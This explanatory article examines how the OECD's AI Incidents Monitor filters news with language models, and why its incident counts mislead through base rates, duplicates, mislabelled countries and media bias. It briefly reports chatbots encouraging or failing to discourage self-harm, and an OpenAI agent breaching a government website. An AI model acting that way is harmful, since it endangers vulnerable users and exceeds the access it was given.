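Only 1% to 3% of the 1,000 daily events in AI news qualify as incidents or hazards. The range reflects two different averages on the OECD's methodology page, which gives about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. On 12 November 2026, the front page had ten entries dated two days earlier, which fits the lower figure, although AIM could have added more for that date later.

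Even an accurate filter struggles with a target this rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 events are incidents, and that a filter has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. (These numbers are invented.) It finds 9 of the 10 incidents, but it also flags 5% of the other 990 events, which is about 50. Precision is then:

9 / (9 + 50) ≈ 15%

About 85% of the flagged events are wrong, even though the filter classifies about 95% of all events correctly. To reach a precision of 89%, the filter could wrongly flag only about one of the 990 events it should reject.

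AIM solves this by filtering repeatedly. The table continues the invented example, with GPT-4o and the article check each assumed to keep 90% of the incidents and 10% of the false alarms they receive.

| After this stage | Incidents left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 8.1 | 5 | 62% |
| Article check | 7.3 | 0.5 | 94% |

Precision rises quickly, but recall falls from 90% to 73%, because no later stage can recover an incident that an earlier stage removed. The first filter should therefore be lenient and pass doubtful cases to the larger model.

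The table is also too optimistic because it treats the stages' mistakes as unrelated. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o work from the same summary, so if it wrongly suggests that a car was driving itself, both models will probably make the same error. The article check is more valuable because it uses different text. But it can't correct a misreading of the definitions that the models share. If they classify any job cut linked to AI as a violation of labour rights, they will do so at every stage.

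A human editor could catch such mistakes, but AIM's published method doesn't include one. People edit the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection that accepts submissions, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

The OECD published precision and recall for the old detector, but its methodology page gives neither for the present method. The abstracts of *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about the system, and *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper based on AIM's data, have no accuracy figures either. GPT-4o is far more capable than RoBERTa and can process whole articles, so the new method is probably better, but these publications don't show by how much.

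This can be measured. *RiskNet* (2026), a similar project that extracts AI risk incidents from the news, reports a precision of 90% and a recall of 76% for articles about specific events. The project used 6,124 reports on 1,752 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository to test whether its software groups articles correctly. The OECD could test its own merging step on the same reports.

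It could also estimate AIM's precision by having people check a few hundred random entries. Estimating recall would take more work, because the missed incidents are scattered among the 97% to 99% of events that AIM rejects. If AIM misses three incidents in every 1,000 events, people would have to check about 10,000 rejected events to find 30 missed incidents.

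## What do the incident counts show, and how far can they be trusted?

At the end of August 2024, AIM held 12,883 incidents and hazards from 70,612 news articles, as Grobelnik and colleagues reported that year. On 6 December 2026, the OECD's front page for the monitor showed a total of about 19,660. The later total is about half as large again, but the two don't measure the same thing, because the OECD replaced the detector in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since. The new total may therefore leave out many of the 12,883.

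### How fast is the total growing?

The OECD's totals suggest that thousands of old entries have disappeared. On 10 May 2026 it listed about 14,783 incidents and hazards, only 1,900 more than in August 2024. Even at 10 a day, the lower of the OECD's two published averages, AIM would have added about 5,500 entries between the change of method and that date. At least 3,600 older entries must then have disappeared, more than a quarter of the August 2024 total. Either the new models classified them as unrelated to harm, or AIM merged them with other entries.

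Some of them probably did not belong in the count. In 2024 a search for generative AI returned 2,302 incidents and hazards. Grobelnik and colleagues mention one example, Apple's work on an "AI personality" to replace its assistant Siri, which is product news. They also cite a report that put 96% of incidents in the "non-physical" category, which includes harassment, addiction and damage to reputations. If stories like the Apple one were counted as non-physical, the 96% overstates how much of this harm the monitor had found.

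The front page also helps settle whether the right daily average is 10 or 30. The total rose from about 18,935 on 12 November 2026, according to the OECD, to 19,660 on 6 December, an increase of about 725 in 24 days, or 30 a day. From May to November the average was about 22 a day, so the figure of 10 is probably left over from an earlier period. These are net changes, so if the OECD was still deleting old entries in those months, AIM was adding new ones faster than these averages.

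### More incidents, but a smaller share of AI news

According to the front page, incidents have gone down as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. Both can be true. Suppose the news contains 100,000 AI events in one year, and 2,000 of them (2%) are incidents or hazards. A few years later, there are 400,000 AI events and 6,000 incidents or hazards. The number has tripled, but the share has fallen to 1.5%.

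The monitor's developers gave a slightly different account at a conference in Singapore in January 2026, reporting that the number was rising and the share was stable. The two statements may cover different periods. In either case, reports of harm have not grown faster than AI news as a whole.

This is weak evidence about safety, because the share compares news about incidents with all news about AI. If journalists write twice as much about the stock prices of AI companies, the share of incidents falls without anyone being safer. A measure of whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use would have to compare the amount of harm with the amount of use.

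*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that US conversations in which users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million. These harmful conversations increased by two-thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

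The estimates are rough. They extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and the failure rates come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, so the 60% rate is probably much too high for ordinary ones. After allowing for uncertainty, the study gives a weight of 59% to the conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell and 10% to the conclusion that both rose, with the rest too uncertain to classify. Still, the count of harms can rise even when a product has become safer per use.

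Comparing kinds of harm by their share of coverage requires similar care. In February 2026 the OECD published *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a working paper that sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media (such as deepfakes), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The paper finds that the share of coverage increases for some themes, rises and falls for others, and declines for the rest.

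A theme's share of reports can fall without the underlying problem shrinking. If privacy accounts for 20 of 100 reports in one year and 40 of 400 in a later year, its share halves while the number of privacy reports doubles. The paper can show which harms get more attention from newsrooms than others, but a government that wants to know whether privacy violations are becoming rarer needs different data.

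### What does one entry stand for?

AIM's total counts every entry equally, but the entries are very different. Of the first 17 entries on the front page on 6 December, AIM classed 11 as hazards and six as incidents. Three of the hazards were warnings about AI from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Bill Gates.

Only three of the six incidents were specific cases. A South Korean student cheated in exams, a Vietnamese fabric seller copied a designer's work, and a scammer in Taiwan tried to trick an 81-year-old man with AI-generated photos. Bank staff and police stopped the scam before the man lost any money. The other three were general stories, including one about AI fraud that costs Brazil up to 57.8 billion reais a year. The total counts each incident once, whether it is one failed scam or fraud across a whole country.

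Two days of news are a small sample, and hazards were unusually common on those days. *A pragmatic classification framework* reports that AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026, so incidents made up 63% of the total. Quoting the combined total as the number of "AI incidents" therefore overstates the incident count by more than half.

The total also includes duplicates. Two entries dated 4 December report the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, to below $50,000, after investors began to worry that AI could break its encryption. AIM's merging step missed this pair despite the shared date. Two more entries, one on a fund to protect cryptocurrencies and one on browser makers dropping an encryption standard, arose from the same worry. These two describe separate events, but a reader might take the four hazards for four separate dangers.

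Articles published after AIM's four-day window may add more duplicates. On 10 November 2026 AIM listed Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident, because an OpenAI agent had breached a government website in June. If AIM also recorded the breach in June, it counted the same incident twice. Event Registry is weaker at matching small stories across languages, which probably creates further duplicates.

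The chatbot study gives an idea of how much duplicates and general stories can affect the counts. Its search of AIM's American entries found eight that matched the question about self-harm in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025, too few to show a trend.

This subject may be close to the worst case, since a suicide linked to a chatbot often leads to a lawsuit and months of commentary, so dividing AIM's whole total by 25 would be wrong. But a count for a single subject can't be trusted much until someone has read the entries.

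### Why did a search for Slovenia find Microsoft?

An entry's labels can be wrong even when the story is real. When Grobelnik and colleagues searched AIM for Slovenia in 2024, they found two entries based on 25 articles. One was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions, and its only visible connection with Slovenia was a remark that the company had easily used more electricity than the country.

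The old software had apparently treated a country mentioned in the text as the place where the event happened. This one mistake made up half of Slovenia's record, which had only two results. The same mistake would hardly affect the figures for a country with thousands of entries, so comparisons between small countries are the least reliable.

It is also debatable whether the story describes an AI hazard at all. AIM labelled it a "non-physical hazard" to the environment, the public interest and human rights. One reason to include it is that the OECD's definitions cover indirect harm to the environment, and the headline attributed a 30% jump in emissions to Microsoft's push into AI. But a company's emissions come from many activities over a whole year, and the story doesn't describe a particular event in which an AI system caused harm.

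The definitions are probably broad enough to allow the entry. But if the extra emissions count as harm, the harm has already occurred, and "incident" would be a better label than "hazard". Correcting the country would remove the story from Slovenia's count but not from the world total, while rejecting it as a hazard would lower both.

AIM's current method asks a language model for the country where the event occurred, which should prevent most mistakes of this kind. Many entries still have no obvious location. The head of MI6 gave her warning in Doha, but AIM tagged it as British. It tagged a data breach at Anthropic, an American company, as Korean because the story was about Korean customers. Both choices are reasonable, but a map of the results mixes places where people were harmed with speakers' home countries.

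### Which harms reach the news?

The OECD starts from media reports because many incidents never become public, and it expects the reported ones to be a small subset of the total. The chatbot study describes six filters an incident must pass to be counted. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise that AI played a part, and a record must survive. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition.

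Losses at these filters compound. If 70% of incidents passed each one, 0.7⁶, or about 12%, would reach the database. The real rates are unknown and differ greatly between harms. An American chatbot's shocking answer can go viral within hours, while a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes may never make the news if it is used in a country where few people speak English.

Incident counts can still show trends when newspapers report only some incidents, as long as the share they report stays about the same. If they always report 12%, twice as many reports mean twice as many incidents. That assumption is reasonable for a narrow subject over a short period. It is much weaker for the years since 2014, when AIM's data begin, because newspapers have become far more interested in AI. A minor chatbot failure that no editor would have printed in 2016 can make headlines now.

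Another defence is that the counts give a minimum. The chatbot study argues that AIM's counts probably do this for most harms, despite duplicates, because so many cases go unreported. That seems right, but the minimum can be too low to be useful. The three cases from 2025 involved four people, while the study's estimate for that year was 4 million harmful conversations.

Language is another source of bias, although AIM clearly doesn't rely on English alone now. Its recent entries include local stories from Bulgaria, Hungary, Türkiye and Vietnam. One entry, about insider trading in China, gives the slang term for it in Chinese characters, which an English-language newspaper would be unlikely to print. In September 2026, the OECD's language filter listed only Arabic, English, French and German, so it probably doesn't cover every language in the data.

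Broad coverage can still be uneven. South Korea had three of the first 17 entries on the front page of 12 November, as many as the United States, which has more than six times as many people. Koreans may use AI more, or Korean newspapers may report its misuse more eagerly. A handful of entries can't show which explanation is right, and neither can AIM's country totals unless they are adjusted for how much news Event Registry collects from each country.

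The OECD doesn't verify the reports. Readers can look at the articles behind an entry, but agreement between newspapers adds little when they rely on the same police statement or company announcement, as they often do. On its methodology page, the OECD says that AIM is meant to track "actual AI incidents and hazards". On the front page, the OECD calls it an "automated media discourse monitor", which more accurately describes what it does now.

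### How does the AI Incident Database compare?

The human-edited AI Incident Database also depends mainly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Its founders followed the example of aviation, where studying past accidents has made flying much safer. They wanted to help product managers, risk officers and engineers avoid repeating known failures, which requires well-described cases more than complete counts.

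The table combines the totals above with figures from *A pragmatic classification framework* and *AI Incident Roundup*, the database's review of new cases (Atherton, 2026).

| | AIM | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Size in spring 2026 | 14,530 incidents and hazards | 1,460 incidents |
| Pace in 2026 | 22 to 30 a day | Just over one a day (February to April) |
| Delay | Usually one to four days | No fixed limit; editors also add old cases |
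| Source of reports | Event Registry | Public submissions and editors' own searches |
| Selection | Language models | Human editors |

AIM is faster and about ten times larger than the AI Incident Database, but size is a poor guide to how many real cases each contains. For the question about chatbots and self-harm, the AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, six of which were individual cases, while AIM's 77 entries contained three individual cases. The comparison is a little unfair to AIM, because the researchers searched only entries with certain labels and would have missed any that AIM had labelled wrongly.

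Human editors don't remove every problem. Three of the other entries in the AI Incident Database were safety tests and three were general stories, two of which raised the estimated number of harmful conversations from a handful to between 10,014 and 110,025. The database is also selective, because 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions and most of them seem to submit articles they happen to come across.

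Its incident count has risen, as AIM's has. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that the count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. This gives only modest support to AIM's trend, since both collections depend on the news and would grow if newspapers became more interested in AI.

Editors' searches also affect the trend. Atherton writes that many of the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 were older cases found through searches, especially in media outside the English-speaking world. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of the database's incidents, warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample and that its trends are only indicative.

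Merging several databases would not be simple. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository and found that they had different data fields and slightly different scopes. AIAAIC also accepts controversies. In May 2024 it had 905 entries, compared with 657 in the AI Incident Database.

AIM is the better choice for early notice of a new kind of scam, but the AI Incident Database is usually the safer place to start for counting separate cases or finding out what went wrong in each.

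### Court rulings and open submissions

The OECD plans to add sources that don't depend on newspapers. It is developing a way for anyone to submit incidents, based on a common reporting framework, and wants to include court rulings and regulators' decisions. Members of the Global Partnership on AI approved the framework in early 2025, according to *ОЕСР* (2026), in which Ukraine's national repository of academic texts (НРАТ) summarizes the February working paper. It adds that most of what large AI companies know about incidents stays confidential, so court cases and media reports give only a partial picture.

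Progress has been slow. In 2024, Grobelnik and colleagues already expected open submissions. The OECD listed court rulings and regulators' decisions as next steps in September 2025 and again in December 2026, when the submission process was still in development.

Court rulings would help most with verification, because a judge has examined the evidence. But they would arrive years after many of the harms and miss cases that the parties settle. Submissions could reveal harms that no reporter noticed, but such a system can depend heavily on a few active contributors, as the AI Incident Database does.

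New laws will not fill the gap soon. *A pragmatic classification framework* found that, as of May 2026, the EU required some AI companies to report serious incidents but did not require authorities to publish the reports. California's rules covered only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and they did not provide for public disclosure either.

If the OECD adds these sources, it will need to keep the news counts separate. Otherwise AIM's total will jump when the first court rulings arrive, and the chart will show a surge even though the incidents happened years earlier.
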